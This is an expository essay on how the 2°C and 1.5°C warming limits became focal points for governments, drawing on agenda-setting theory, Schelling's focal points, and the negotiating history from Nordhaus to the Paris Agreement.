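# Temperature targets and carbon budgets as focal points for a gradual problem

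## Slow problems, focusing events and focal points

Temperature targets are limits on global warming that governments have set collectively. The best known are 2°C and 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level (the average global temperature of 1850–1900). Both appear in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, whose parties agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists can calculate a remaining carbon budget from either limit. This is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that the world can still emit, from a stated date, while keeping a stated chance of staying below the limit. Governments, companies and courts have used these numbers to work out deadlines, emission cuts and legal duties.

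Warming is gradual. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put the human-caused rise at 0.27°C per decade, or a few hundredths of a degree each year. The problem doesn't become intolerable on any particular day, so there is no day on which governments plainly have to act. The temperature limits gave them something else to organise around. Since 2023 some governments have also written numerical thresholds into rules for artificial intelligence, whose risks may also build up gradually.

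### How a problem gets a government's attention

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who asked in a 1984 book why governments take up some problems and not others. He started from the older "garbage can" model of organisations, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises as problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding that often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams: the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions that experts and advocates have ready, and politics (who holds office, what interest groups want and what mood the country seems to be in). When the streams join, a window opens for a while and a new policy can be adopted.

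Officials may learn of a problem from statistics or from how existing programmes are working, but Kingdon thought this was often not enough. He wrote that problems "need a little push" (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021), which a focusing event provides. He used the term loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) considers that too broad, and most researchers of disaster policy use his own definition, from 1997. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms an identifiable place or community, or reveals that it could be harmed, and that the public and policymakers learn of at virtually the same moment. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock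 in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law.

Gradual warming meets almost none of that definition's criteria. It is harmful, but it is continuous rather than sudden and rare, and it affects the whole planet. People also did not all learn of it at the same time. Oppenheimer and Petsonk, in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, describe how the news reached American politicians piecemeal. Senator Abraham Ribicoff heard of the danger from the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, in the late 1970s, and Senator John Chafee convened hearings on it some years later, after a scientific conference in Austria. Tosun and Howlett (2021), in *Managing slow onset events related to climate change*, note that it is natural to expect policymakers to pay less attention to such problems than to shocks, but they treat this as still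 to be established.

Single disasters do fit the idea of a focusing event. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) describe a near-constant stream of potential focusing events, supplied by the heatwaves, floods and wildfires that climate change makes worse. There are two reasons to doubt that these events will lead to a policy on emissions. First, a flood mostly opens a window for policy about floods, and Kopp and colleagues themselves expect extreme coastal flooding to lead to coastal adaptation. Second, disasters leave governments with less money. Galanis (2026) models a government that a disaster has made more worried about the climate but also poorer, because it must pay for repairs. Past a certain severity, the lost money outweighs the added worry, and mitigation policy shrinks even as concern grows. This result is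 theoretical and shows only that this could happen, but the sums involved are substantial, with climate disasters costing about $280 billion in 2023.

The line between a shock and a slow build-up is less sharp than Birkland's definition suggests. DeLeo and colleagues tested the definition on COVID-19 by counting mentions of emerging diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020 and comparing them with case numbers. By the definition, the pandemic should not have counted as a focusing event, because it was global, experts had expected something like it, and American officials knew of the virus weeks before the public did. Yet it dominated both agendas. DeLeo and colleagues argue that indicators can draw attention as an event does if they accumulate fast enough. In their account, slow, lasting problems like the avian influenza of the 2000s give policymakers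 time to prepare, but policymakers mostly use it to adjust existing arrangements, such as liability rules for vaccine makers, without addressing the causes. They leave climate change to later research, but it would seem to belong with the slow problems in their scheme.

They also observe that during the pandemic people seemed to pay less attention to the daily counts than to round-number milestones such as 100,000 cases, a million cases and 100,000 deaths. They offer no measurements to support this impression. If it is right, round numbers can divide a continuous series into something a little like events.

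### Focal points

Attention is only part of the difficulty. Nearly two hundred governments also have to agree on one level of ambition from a continuous range, and what each is willing to do depends partly on what it expects the others to do. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how people coordinate in such situations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Schelling (1980) put a puzzle to an admittedly unscientific sample of people. They had to meet somebody in New York City. Nobody had named a place, they could not communicate, and the other person had received the same instructions. Where would they go? An absolute majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when he asked at what time, virtually all of them said noon. (He ran the test in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to the city arrive at Grand Central, and he suspected that this mattered.)

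People chose the booth because they expected the other person to choose it, and to expect the same of them, even though it has no special merit as a place to meet. The booth was a focal point, an option that people who must coordinate settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. A focal point has to be conspicuous, and it helps a great deal if it is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who preferred crossroads went to four different ones. Numbers can be conspicuous too. When Schelling asked 41 people to name the same sum of money, all but three gave a power of ten.

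Schelling thought that focal points mattered even when the parties could talk to each other, as governments negotiating a treaty can. In most bargaining each side would rather concede a little more than leave with nothing, and both know it. Any position therefore invites a further push unless something distinguishes it from the positions next to it. A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, whereas one who retreats to 49 looks as if he will keep conceding. The case for stopping at the conspicuous point may be weak, but the negotiator can ask "If not here, where?", which would be less convincing at any neighbouring point. Schelling's example was the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, whose members considered many formulas for their contributions and settled on a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. The United States had wanted that formula, and whoever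 can make a number conspicuous may gain a good deal by it.

Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, applied the idea to the 2°C limit, which began as an economist's passing remark in the 1970s. They compare it with the urban speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour in much of Europe. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and a limit of 100 would make it too dangerous, but neither consideration explains why the limit is 50 rather than 47 or 53. People settle on 50 because it is round and because traffic is safer when everyone observes the same limit. Jaeger and Jaeger concede that 3°C or 2°F might have served as well.

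The comparison is weak in one respect, as they partly acknowledge. A driver who sees the sign knows what to do, but a government that accepts 2°C does not yet know what share of the emissions cuts it must make. Schelling's two strangers also both wanted to meet, whereas a country may do best when the others cut their emissions and it does not.

### Agreed limits and natural thresholds

Schelling mentioned both rivers and parallels of latitude as places where armies stop. Armies have stopped at parallels even though a parallel, unlike a river, is only a line on a map.

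Climate policy involves both agreed limits and natural thresholds, and people often confuse them. An agreed limit is a number that people choose not to cross, whether or not anything abrupt happens there. A natural threshold is a point at which the system itself changes abruptly. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) drew this distinction in *Planetary Boundaries*. Thresholds are "intrinsic features" of a system, while boundaries are "human-determined values" that people set at what they judge a safe distance from danger. How much distance is safe depends on how much risk a society will accept, which can't be settled by measurement. For CO2 in the air, they thought the danger zone ran from 350 to 550 parts per million, and they set their boundary at the cautious end, 350.

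Natural thresholds, or tipping points, are a serious worry. A review that the University of Exeter publicised in 2026 lists the dieback of tropical coral reefs and of the Amazon rainforest, and the melting of permafrost and major ice sheets. These thresholds are hard to locate. Kopp and colleagues cite an estimate of between 1.4°C and 8°C for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. In at least some climate models, identical emissions cause the collapse in one run and not in the next, so there may be no single temperature that triggers it. Ritchie and Wunderling point out that a system can also pass its critical level without tipping, if the excess is brief enough.

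1.5°C and 2°C are agreed limits. Kopp and colleagues say that fear of tipping points arguably helped to get them adopted, but that the main grounds were economic harm and the protection of vulnerable people, and that science cannot identify an increment of warming that separates a dangerous climate from a catastrophic one. The research group Climate Analytics (2025) defends 1.5°C as "an ethical and moral boundary", a strong claim about how much harm is acceptable that does not depend on a physical threshold at that temperature.

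Interviews and surveys from 2017 found that this confusion was also common among participants in the UN climate negotiations. Kopp and colleagues worry that people who believe in a cliff at 1.5°C may give up once the world has passed it, or may back drastic interventions in the atmosphere to stay just below it. They also worry that these people may stop believing the scientists if no cliff appears. Kopp and colleagues present these concerns as hypotheses, which will soon be tested because warming is now close to 1.5°C.

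### The convention, the IPCC and the pledges

The parent treaty is the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its Article 2 commits the parties to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that avoids "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference" with the climate, but gives no number. Oppenheimer and Petsonk knew of no other international agreement with a long-term aim so sweeping and so much in need of definition. Most of the decisions in this history come from the parties' annual meetings.

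The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It does no research of its own. Every several years, scientists assess the published literature for it, and governments approve the summaries line by line. It advises on what a given amount of warming would do and leaves the choice of a limit to governments.

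The Paris Agreement, adopted under the convention, combines a collective temperature goal with national pledges, officially called nationally determined contributions. Every five years, each country decides what to pledge and submits a new climate plan, which should go further than its last. Countries also review their collective progress every five years, between rounds of plans. They must submit plans and report on them, but the treaty sets no penalty for missing a target and does not divide the global limit into national shares. The round due in 2025 illustrates the weakness of this arrangement. By that October, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *Temperature overshoot and tipping points*, the new plans promised cuts 1.6 billion tonnes deeper than the old ones but still left emissions 26.5 billion tonnes above a path consistent with 1.5°C. For comparison, the world emitted about 57 billion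 tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024.

### What counts as 1.5°C of warming

The Paris Agreement does not specify how to measure the warming it limits. The IPCC typically measures from the 1850–1900 average, which it uses to approximate the pre-industrial climate, although a little warming probably occurred earlier. The end point is harder to define because several figures for current warming are in use, and Forster and colleagues show how much they differ.

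| Measure | Warming above 1850–1900 |
|---|---|
| Observed, 2024 alone | 1.51°C |
| Observed, 2025 alone | 1.39°C |
| Human-caused, 2025 | 1.37°C |
| Observed, average of 2016–2025 | 1.26°C |
| Observed, average of 2006–2025 | 1.10°C |

(The last row combines their averages for the two decades.)

A single year's temperature is a poor guide to human-caused warming because natural swings, such as the Pacific's alternation between El Niño and La Niña, push it up or down. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 was 0.15°C hotter than human influence alone would have made it, and 2022 slightly cooler. A single year above 1.5°C, such as 2024, therefore does not breach the limit. Forster and colleagues use three statistical methods to separate the effects of greenhouse gases and other pollution from those of volcanoes, the sun and the climate's own variability. The resulting estimate changes smoothly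 from year to year but is uncertain, with a likely range of 1.1°C to 1.7°C for 2025.

Averaging over a long period also removes the swings, but it delays the result. The IPCC's 2021 assessment used 20-year averages and dated the crossing of a limit to the midpoint of the first 20-year period whose average exceeded it. The average for 2006–2025 describes the climate of about 2016, and the figure for today requires another ten years of temperature data. At the present rate, human-caused warming would reach 1.5°C around 2030, but a 20-year average of observations centred on that date will not be available until about 2040.

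## How 2°C became the agreed limit

The 2°C limit grew out of a passing remark by William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, Nordhaus (1975) asked what it would cost to keep the CO2 in the air below a ceiling. He needed a ceiling for his model and knew of nobody who had proposed one. As a first approximation, he thought it reasonable to keep the climate within its normal long-term range. Past climates had varied by about 5°C either way, and the present one was already near the warm end, so another 2°C or 3°C would take the world outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years.

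He measured warming from the temperature of the 1970s, not from the pre-industrial level, and the ceiling he used was on CO2 concentration. He set it at double the original level, which studies of the time expected to warm the surface by between 0.6°C and 2.4°C. He also tried a stricter and a looser ceiling to see how the costs changed. He called the procedure "deeply unsatisfactory" and its results rough guesses.

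Nordhaus repeated the argument in a 1977 paper and added a graph of past and projected temperatures, which Jaeger and Jaeger regard as the first suggestion of 2°C as a critical limit. The suggestion had no influence on policy for over a decade. Nordhaus had forgotten making it when Carlo Jaeger asked him about it in 2010. Under the policy that came out best in his later modelling, the world warmed by about 3.5°C. Ice drilled at Vostok in Antarctica supported the factual part of his argument, indicating that temperatures much more than 2°C above those of 1800 had hardly ever occurred in the past 100,000 years. The claim that people ought to stay within this range was his own judgement.

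### Two levels of risk

The next proposal came from the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a panel that three international scientific and UN bodies set up after a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, its experts began with a limit of 0.1°C of warming per decade, based on how forests and coastlines would respond. They added limits on total warming after considering more kinds of damage, including to coral reefs.

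*Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), a report from the Stockholm Environment Institute, proposed two limits on warming, 1°C and 2°C. The contributors had agreed on them at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam and expected later experts to review and adjust them. Warming beyond 1°C might set off "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and damage ecosystems extensively, according to a passage reproduced in Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014). The contributors treated 2°C as an upper limit, beyond which they expected the risk of grave damage to rise rapidly. Governments later adopted this higher limit, which the report did not describe as safe. The lower one may have looked impractical, since about 0.7°C of warming had already happened by the mid-1990s.

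No government had to follow these expert recommendations. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, found that the 2°C figure also appeared at a 1987 meeting of the advisory group in Bellagio, Italy, and in a 1991 "traffic light" scheme that used it to mark the start of dangerous change. They concluded that the target has no single identifiable origin.

### A treaty without a number

Governments were meanwhile negotiating the climate convention, with two kinds of target under discussion. Some targets were based on what seemed politically and economically feasible, such as the 1988 Toronto conference's call for industrial countries to cut their CO2 emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Others were based on the condition of the environment, such as the Dutch government's aim of stabilising greenhouse gases at a concentration that would keep climate change within "tolerable limits".

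Oppenheimer and Petsonk give Austria much of the credit for getting an environmental objective into the climate treaty. Austrian diplomats were proud of the ozone convention concluded in Vienna in 1985, but they knew it set no measurable long-term goal for the atmosphere and did not want to repeat the mistake. They could also move faster than the Dutch, who had to consult their European partners first. At a conference in Geneva in 1990, the Austrians introduced the language about a long-term objective that became the basis of Article 2.

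Negotiators adopted the convention on 9 May 1992, and it took effect on 21 March 1994, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records. Under Article 2, the world must not only keep greenhouse gases below the "dangerous" level but also stabilise them soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to remain secure and for economic development to continue sustainably. This is binding treaty law, but it sets no date. The lack of a number was deliberate, according to an eyewitness account in *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), which recalls that the drafters carefully avoided directing diplomats to a single number or metric. (The article does name a quantity, concentration, but no value for it.)

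Scientists could not simply calculate the missing figure, because danger depends on which losses matter and to whom. Oppenheimer and Petsonk compare two losses that could define it. Coral reefs were already bleaching, and another degree or two might make the damage permanent, but the economic losses would fall mainly on tourism and fishing in particular places. The disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet would be a far larger disaster, but estimates of the local warming needed to cause it ranged from about 2°C to 10°C. Governments might consider the loss of reefs too limited to define danger and the ice sheet's threshold too uncertain. The IPCC, which leaves such choices to governments, did not try to define danger.

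A government or advisory body could therefore propose a number and present it as the meaning of a treaty that nearly every country had ratified. Jaeger and Jaeger argue that the later declarations on 2°C mattered because, although not binding themselves, they strengthened the case for reading the binding treaty as setting that limit.

### The German council's tolerable window

Germany's Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) worked out a limit for the convention's first conference, in Berlin in the spring of 1995. In *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), the council first decided how much climate change people and nature could tolerate, then worked back to the emissions that would keep the climate within those bounds. Most studies had started from emissions and estimated the climate that would follow.

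The council began with two principles, preserving Creation and avoiding unreasonable costs. It derived a "temperature window" from the first. It reasoned that the climate of the recent geological past had shaped today's environment, and that leaving the temperature range of that period would drastically alter ecosystems. The global average had been as low as 10.4°C in the last ice age and as high as 16.1°C in the warm period before it. The council widened this range by half a degree at each end, giving a window from 9.9°C to 16.6°C.

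| Step at the warm end | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the previous warm period | 16.1°C | Evidence, from reconstructions of past climate |
| Margin | + 0.5°C | Judgement |
| Tolerable maximum | 16.6°C | Addition |
| Global average in 1995 | 15.3°C | Evidence, from measurements |
| Warming still tolerable | 1.3°C | Subtraction |
| Warming before 1995 | + 0.7°C | Evidence, added by Jaeger and Jaeger |
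| Limit above the pre-industrial level | 2.0°C | Addition |

The limit depends a good deal on the half-degree margin, which the council explained only as a way of drawing the range generously. Without it, the tolerable warming left in 1995 would have been 0.8°C and the limit would have been 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. A margin of a full degree would have given a limit of 2.5°C.

The council's larger judgement was that the past range is the right guide to what people can tolerate. It did not identify any damage that begins at 16.6°C, so that figure was an agreed limit near the edge of the natural range. The cold end of the window also makes the reasoning look doubtful, since few people would call such conditions tolerable merely because they have happened before. A world at 9.9°C would be colder than the last ice age, and Jaeger and Jaeger point out that the natural range includes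 an ice-covered Europe and sea levels that varied by more than 100 metres.

The second principle led to a limit on the speed of warming, which the council derived from costs. Economists thought that climate damage of 3 to 5 per cent of the world's gross national product, continuing for decades, would seriously disrupt society. The council took 5 per cent as the most that the world could bear, and noted that transfers from western to eastern Germany were costing about that share of German output. Published estimates put the cost of doubling CO2 at only 1 to 2 per cent, with warming of about 0.2°C per decade. But they left out droughts, floods and storms, and the way climate change might worsen other environmental problems. The council assumed that these would raise the cost to 5 per cent, so it set 0.2°C per decade as the maximum speed in the middle of the window.

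The council also assumed that adaptation gets harder near the top of the window, so over the last degree it limited the rate of warming to 0.2°C per decade multiplied by the square root of the degrees remaining. With a quarter of a degree left, the limit would be 0.1°C per decade, and at 16.6°C, the top of the window, it would be zero. The council called its assumptions about costs an "educated guess" and the exercise a thought experiment. It put the warming of 1995 at about 0.07°C per decade, well below its limit. Today's rate of human-caused warming, 0.27°C per decade, would exceed the limit anywhere in the warm half of the window.

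Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a council member and later its chair, told Carlo Jaeger in 2010 that the temperature calculation had come from him. Jaeger and Jaeger think his main contribution was political. In their account, he persuaded Angela Merkel, the environment minister who chaired the Berlin conference, and so started the process that took the number to the world's governments.

### From Luxembourg to Cancún

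On 25 June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers met in Luxembourg to settle their position for the next climate conference. John Gummer reported on the meeting to the British Parliament (Hansard 1996). The IPCC's middle projections at the time, which the European Environment Agency summarised, showed warming of about 2°C between 1990 and 2100. The ministers cited the risk of such an increase, especially its speed, and concluded that global temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level". They said that CO2 concentrations below 550 parts per million should therefore guide efforts to cut emissions. Carbon Brief describes the ministers as the first political body to support the limit formally. Their conclusion gave the EU a negotiating position but placed no obligation on countries outside it.

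Other governments showed little interest for about a decade. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrial countries for 2008 to 2012, based mostly on what seemed feasible, and contained no temperature goal. When the EU took up 2°C again in 2005, it was almost alone in wanting a numerical long-term objective. Small island states mentioned the figure only to say it was too high, and soon began to press for 1.5°C. In 2008 American officials reportedly removed the 2°C figure from a draft that Merkel, by then chancellor, had proposed for the G8 summit of leading industrial countries.

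In July 2009 the G8 recognised "the scientific view" that warming ought not to exceed 2°C, and the Major Economies Forum, which included China, India, Brazil and Russia, made a similar statement. Neither statement was legally binding. At Copenhagen that December, governments failed to agree on the binding treaty many had hoped for. A group of leaders instead produced the Copenhagen Accord, which also endorsed 2°C, but the full conference took note of it without adopting it.

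The parties to the convention formally adopted the limit a year later in Cancún, Mexico. They agreed to hold the increase below 2°C "above pre-industrial levels", a baseline that the Copenhagen text had left out. Unlike the accord, this was an official decision under the convention, though it did not specify how much any country should cut its emissions.

### Why temperature displaced concentration

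The choice of a temperature limit is odd in one respect, because the convention had asked for a limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases. These gases mix evenly through the air, and instruments can measure them precisely. Their concentration fluctuates less than temperature does and rises before the warming it causes, so it gives earlier notice. Oppenheimer and Petsonk thought concentration was the better tool for regulation. They also doubted the main argument for temperature, that it is closer to the harm, because people and ecosystems experience local climates rather than the global average.

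Concentrations were a difficult target partly because the right number kept changing. The EU's 550 ppm was roughly twice the pre-industrial level. Scientists had long estimated the eventual warming from such a doubling, called the climate sensitivity, at 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with a best guess of 2.5°C to 3°C. Holding CO2 at 550 ppm would therefore probably have broken the 2°C limit. The ministers did say "lower than 550", but not how much lower. By 2001 an IPCC report had linked 2°C to about 450 ppm of CO2, and a chapter of the 2007 assessment gave about 400 ppm as the level needed for a likely chance of staying within the limit. Each revision would have meant renegotiating a concentration target, but supporters of 2°C could keep their number and accept that it now required deeper cuts.

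Temperature was also easier to explain to the public and could be linked to both emissions and damage. Cointe and colleagues add that a temperature target committed governments to less. The EU had intended governments to use 2°C to derive a greenhouse gas concentration, then a year for emissions to peak, cuts for 2020 and 2050, and a division of those cuts between rich and developing countries. The United States, China and India resisted such a fixed programme. China proposed energy efficiency as the measure but found little support.

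These countries could accept 2°C on its own because it left open what chance of failure was tolerable, which concentration followed from that, and who would make the cuts. At Copenhagen they kept the temperature limit and dropped the other three elements. Cointe and colleagues wrote that governments had agreed on the formulation that was "the vaguest and the least directly binding".

Cointe and colleagues' evidence for the shift includes a count of terms in scientific papers, expert reports and negotiating texts. Mentions of 2°C and of concentration targets rose together until about 2007 and dipped as formal negotiations began, after which 2°C moved far ahead. Concentrations had disappeared from the draft agreement by the time of Copenhagen. The counting tool was rudimentary and probably missed some synonyms, so the exact totals deserve little weight, but missed synonyms alone are unlikely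 to explain a change this large. The counts cannot establish why the shift happened, so Cointe and colleagues rely on their reading of the parties' positions to explain it.

### Scientific finding, political choice or joint product

The G8 and the Copenhagen Accord both attributed the limit to science. The Stockholm Environment Institute encourages a similar view by calling its 1990 report the key source of the target. Cointe and colleagues reject this account, and write that scientists never explicitly said that warming should stay below 2°C. That goes too far, because the experts in Rotterdam recommended limits and the German council in effect did too. The IPCC, however, did not recommend one. Jaeger and Jaeger claim that no IPCC document had discussed the target, but Cointe and colleagues quote a 2001 passage that does. The passage reports the EU's decision and adds that this did "not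 imply an agreement upon desirability". Yet in 2005 the EU's ministers said they had based their 1996 decision on an IPCC assessment.

Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, traces the number to heuristics, the rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s to guide research and policy. This describes the early proposals well. Nordhaus needed a ceiling for a model, the traffic-light scheme needed a temperature at which red began, and the German council needed a limit for its window, but nobody had discovered a threshold at 2°C in any of these cases.

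Cointe and colleagues go further and treat the target as a joint product of science and politics. Researchers studied 2°C partly because policymakers had mentioned it, and policymakers cited it partly because researchers were studying it. Cointe and colleagues call the target a "boundary object", meaning something that different groups can use in their own ways while still recognising it as the same thing. This would explain why nobody claimed to have invented the number, and why a climate modeller, an economist and a diplomat could all use it while meaning different things. It explains less about why the number was 2 rather than 2.5. That choice seems to have depended on particular judgements, such as the German council's half-degree margin, and critics have called the target arbitrary for that reason.

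The case for calling the 2°C limit a political choice is strongest for the years after 1996, when governments kept the limit even though research did not converge on it. The 2007 IPCC assessment and other studies found that several kinds of serious risk began at lower temperatures than earlier work had suggested, which should have lowered the limit if it had simply followed the evidence. Other studies found that the world was increasingly unlikely to stay below 2°C, which might have led governments to raise the limit.

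## How small island states put 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement

By 2015 it looked increasingly unlikely that the world would stay below 2°C, yet in Paris that year governments added a stricter limit of 1.5°C. The campaign for it came from the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating bloc with 44 members and observers, all islands or low-lying coastal countries. They have small economies and have contributed very little to warming, so they had few emission cuts to bargain with and no economic leverage.

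Island governments founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) in 1990, at a climate conference in Geneva. *Leading from the Frontline* (Morgan, Carter and Manoa, 2024) describes an early sign of its influence. In 1994 AOSIS proposed a draft protocol, written by Nauru, under which industrial countries would cut their CO2 emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Governments never adopted it, but China and India based their own proposal on it, and the United States found it harder to defend its preference for merely stabilising emissions.

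### From Copenhagen to Cancún

In 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) asked the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research what 2°C of warming would do to its members. The researchers expected devastating consequences, and at the UN talks that December AOSIS called for a limit of 1.5°C. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of low-lying atolls, wanted warming to stay "well below" even that, according to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*. The Potsdam study gave the islands a reason to reject 2°C, but neither Webster nor Morgan and colleagues suggest that it identified 1.5°C as the right alternative. The number was conspicuous, though, because it is halfway between 1 and 2, and it fit a rhyming slogan, "1.5 to stay alive", which the islands were using by the Copenhagen conference in December 2009.

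At Copenhagen, Tuvalu and AOSIS proposed the text of a binding protocol that would limit warming to 1.5°C and cut global emissions by 85 per cent by 2050. Tuvalu's envoy halted the talks at one stage. Rich countries and large developing ones opposed the islands, and some delegates blamed Tuvalu for splitting the developing world. Four months earlier, Australia had persuaded Pacific leaders to sign a regional statement in favour of 2°C. When the Pacific leaders returned to 1.5°C at the conference, Tuvalu's prime minister complained that his Australian counterpart, Kevin Rudd, was lobbying them to weaken their position. According to one account of the final hours, Chinese delegates wanted the figure removed from the text, and President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives asked them, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?"

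The Copenhagen Accord made 2°C the main goal and committed governments only to considering 1.5°C. A year later in Cancún, the parties to the climate convention formally adopted 2°C, and the island states again failed to get 1.5°C into the goal. But the same decision required the parties to review periodically whether 2°C was adequate. In the first review, from 2013 to 2015, they had to consider strengthening the limit, "including in relation to a temperature rise of 1.5 °C".

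This clause committed nobody to a lower limit, but it kept 1.5°C on the official agenda for five years when it might otherwise have disappeared. In October 2015 a writer for Common Dreams, a campaigning American news site, complained that the press and many climate activists now spoke only of 2°C. The timing also turned out to help the islands, because in 2011 governments set 2015 as the deadline for a new climate treaty. The review's findings would therefore arrive just as governments were deciding what to put in it.

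### What the experts said about 2°C

The parties carried out much of the review through a "structured expert dialogue", a series of meetings at which government delegates questioned scientists directly. According to the UN climate convention's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (UNFCCC, 2015), more than 70 experts took part between June 2013 and February 2015, many of them from the IPCC. Delegates asked about 260 questions and received over 330 answers.

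The experts would not say what level of warming was dangerous, and Chris Field of the IPCC reminded delegates that the answer involved value judgements. The two officials who ran the dialogue nevertheless concluded that it was inadequate to treat 2°C as a "guardrail" up to which the world would be safe, as many people had done. Their reason was that warming of only 0.85°C was already causing harm that some communities could not adapt to. They suggested thinking of 2°C as a "defence line", an upper limit that governments should defend stringently, although less warming would be preferable.

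Their finding on 1.5°C was more tentative. Researchers had studied it much less than 2°C, so the science was "less robust". At 1.5°C, up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive, sea-level rise might stay below a metre, and most species could probably move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate. The experts found it hard to assess how much difference the lower limit would make to farming and human societies. It would also cost more. In the scenarios available to them, the temperature rose past 1.5°C before falling again, which required removing CO2 from the air on a large scale, and that carried its own risks.

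The officials concluded that governments might take the precautionary course of aiming as far below 2°C as possible, with a buffer zone "keeping warming well below 2 °C". The phrase "well below 2 °C" appeared in the Paris Agreement seven months later. The report had at least given the phrase a respectable technical basis, though the negotiators may not have taken it from the dialogue.

At talks in Bonn in June 2015, Third World Network recorded China and Saudi Arabia questioning whether the review should lead to a substantive decision rather than a purely procedural one. Other delegates warned against picking and choosing from the findings, Chiew reported in *2013-2015 review*. In October the draft treaty still contained three alternatives in brackets: below 2°C, below 2°C or 1.5°C, and below 1.5°C. Negotiators had added the last one only that month.

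### The High Ambition Coalition

By the second week of the Paris conference, 106 countries supported 1.5°C, a majority of those present. Morgan and colleagues put the number of supporters at already more than 100 by the end of the Copenhagen conference, where the proposal failed. By the end of the Paris conference, the islands had also gained allies among the countries able to block an agreement.

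Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, did much of the work of finding allies for the small island states. Climate negotiations tended to stall on the division between rich and developing countries, so he set out to build a group that included both. During 2015 he brought together foreign ministers from about 15 countries, who met secretly at least three times to agree on common positions and wrote their sensitive messages by hand. In Paris, the United States and African, Caribbean and Pacific countries joined them, and de Brum announced the High Ambition Coalition at a press conference halfway through the talks. It grew to more than 100 countries, including the members of the European Union.

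De Brum also recruited Brazil, which usually negotiated alongside China, India and South Africa. He brokered wording on the temperature goal that Brazil could accept, and Morgan and colleagues think Brazil's support helped keep China and India from vetoing the treaty. That September, Australia had refused to endorse 1.5°C in a statement by Pacific leaders. When it asked to join the coalition in Paris, de Brum replied that he looked forward to hearing what more it might do to qualify.

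### Two limits in one sentence

The conference adopted the treaty at 7:29 pm on 12 December, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015). Article 2.1(a), as published by the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv, includes among the treaty's aims "holding" the rise in the world's average temperature to "well below 2 °C" above the pre-industrial level, and also "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C". It states that the lower limit would significantly reduce the risks of climate change.

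The agreement uses a stronger verb for 2°C than for 1.5°C. "Holding" describes a result, while "pursuing efforts" describes conduct, so governments could fail to keep warming to 1.5°C and still maintain that they had complied. The sentence also leaves "well below" undefined and leaves open whether warming may temporarily exceed 1.5°C. AOSIS had asked for "well below 1.5", but the agreement applied "well below" to 2°C and the weaker verb to 1.5°C. Countries that had opposed 1.5°C could still regard 2°C as the real limit. Island governments could point out that a treaty now named 1.5°C and described it as less risky than 2°C.

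Governments adopted the 1.5°C goal without knowing what it would require. In the decision that accompanies the treaty, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), they noted with concern that existing national pledges would lead to annual emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, while a path to 2°C required 40 billion. They gave no figure for 1.5°C and said a future scientific report would identify one.

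### The bargain over loss and damage

Besides the temperature goal, the islands' aims included a separate article on "loss and damage", the harm from climate change that people cannot avoid by adapting, such as the loss of land to the sea. AOSIS had been proposing an arrangement to address such harm for about 25 years. In *Reading Between the Red Lines*, Burkett (2016) describes how the issue became one of the hardest disputes in Paris. The islands would not join a treaty without such an article, and rich countries, particularly the United States, would not accept one that might expose them to compensation claims.

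Both sides got the minimum they wanted. Article 8 of the treaty deals with loss and damage separately from adaptation, and paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision states that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The islands also gave up the money for loss and damage that earlier drafts had promised. Article 8 provides no source of funding, and the treaty's article on finance does not mention loss and damage. In place of a proposed body to help people displaced by climate change, which Australia opposed, the islands got a task force that would only make recommendations.

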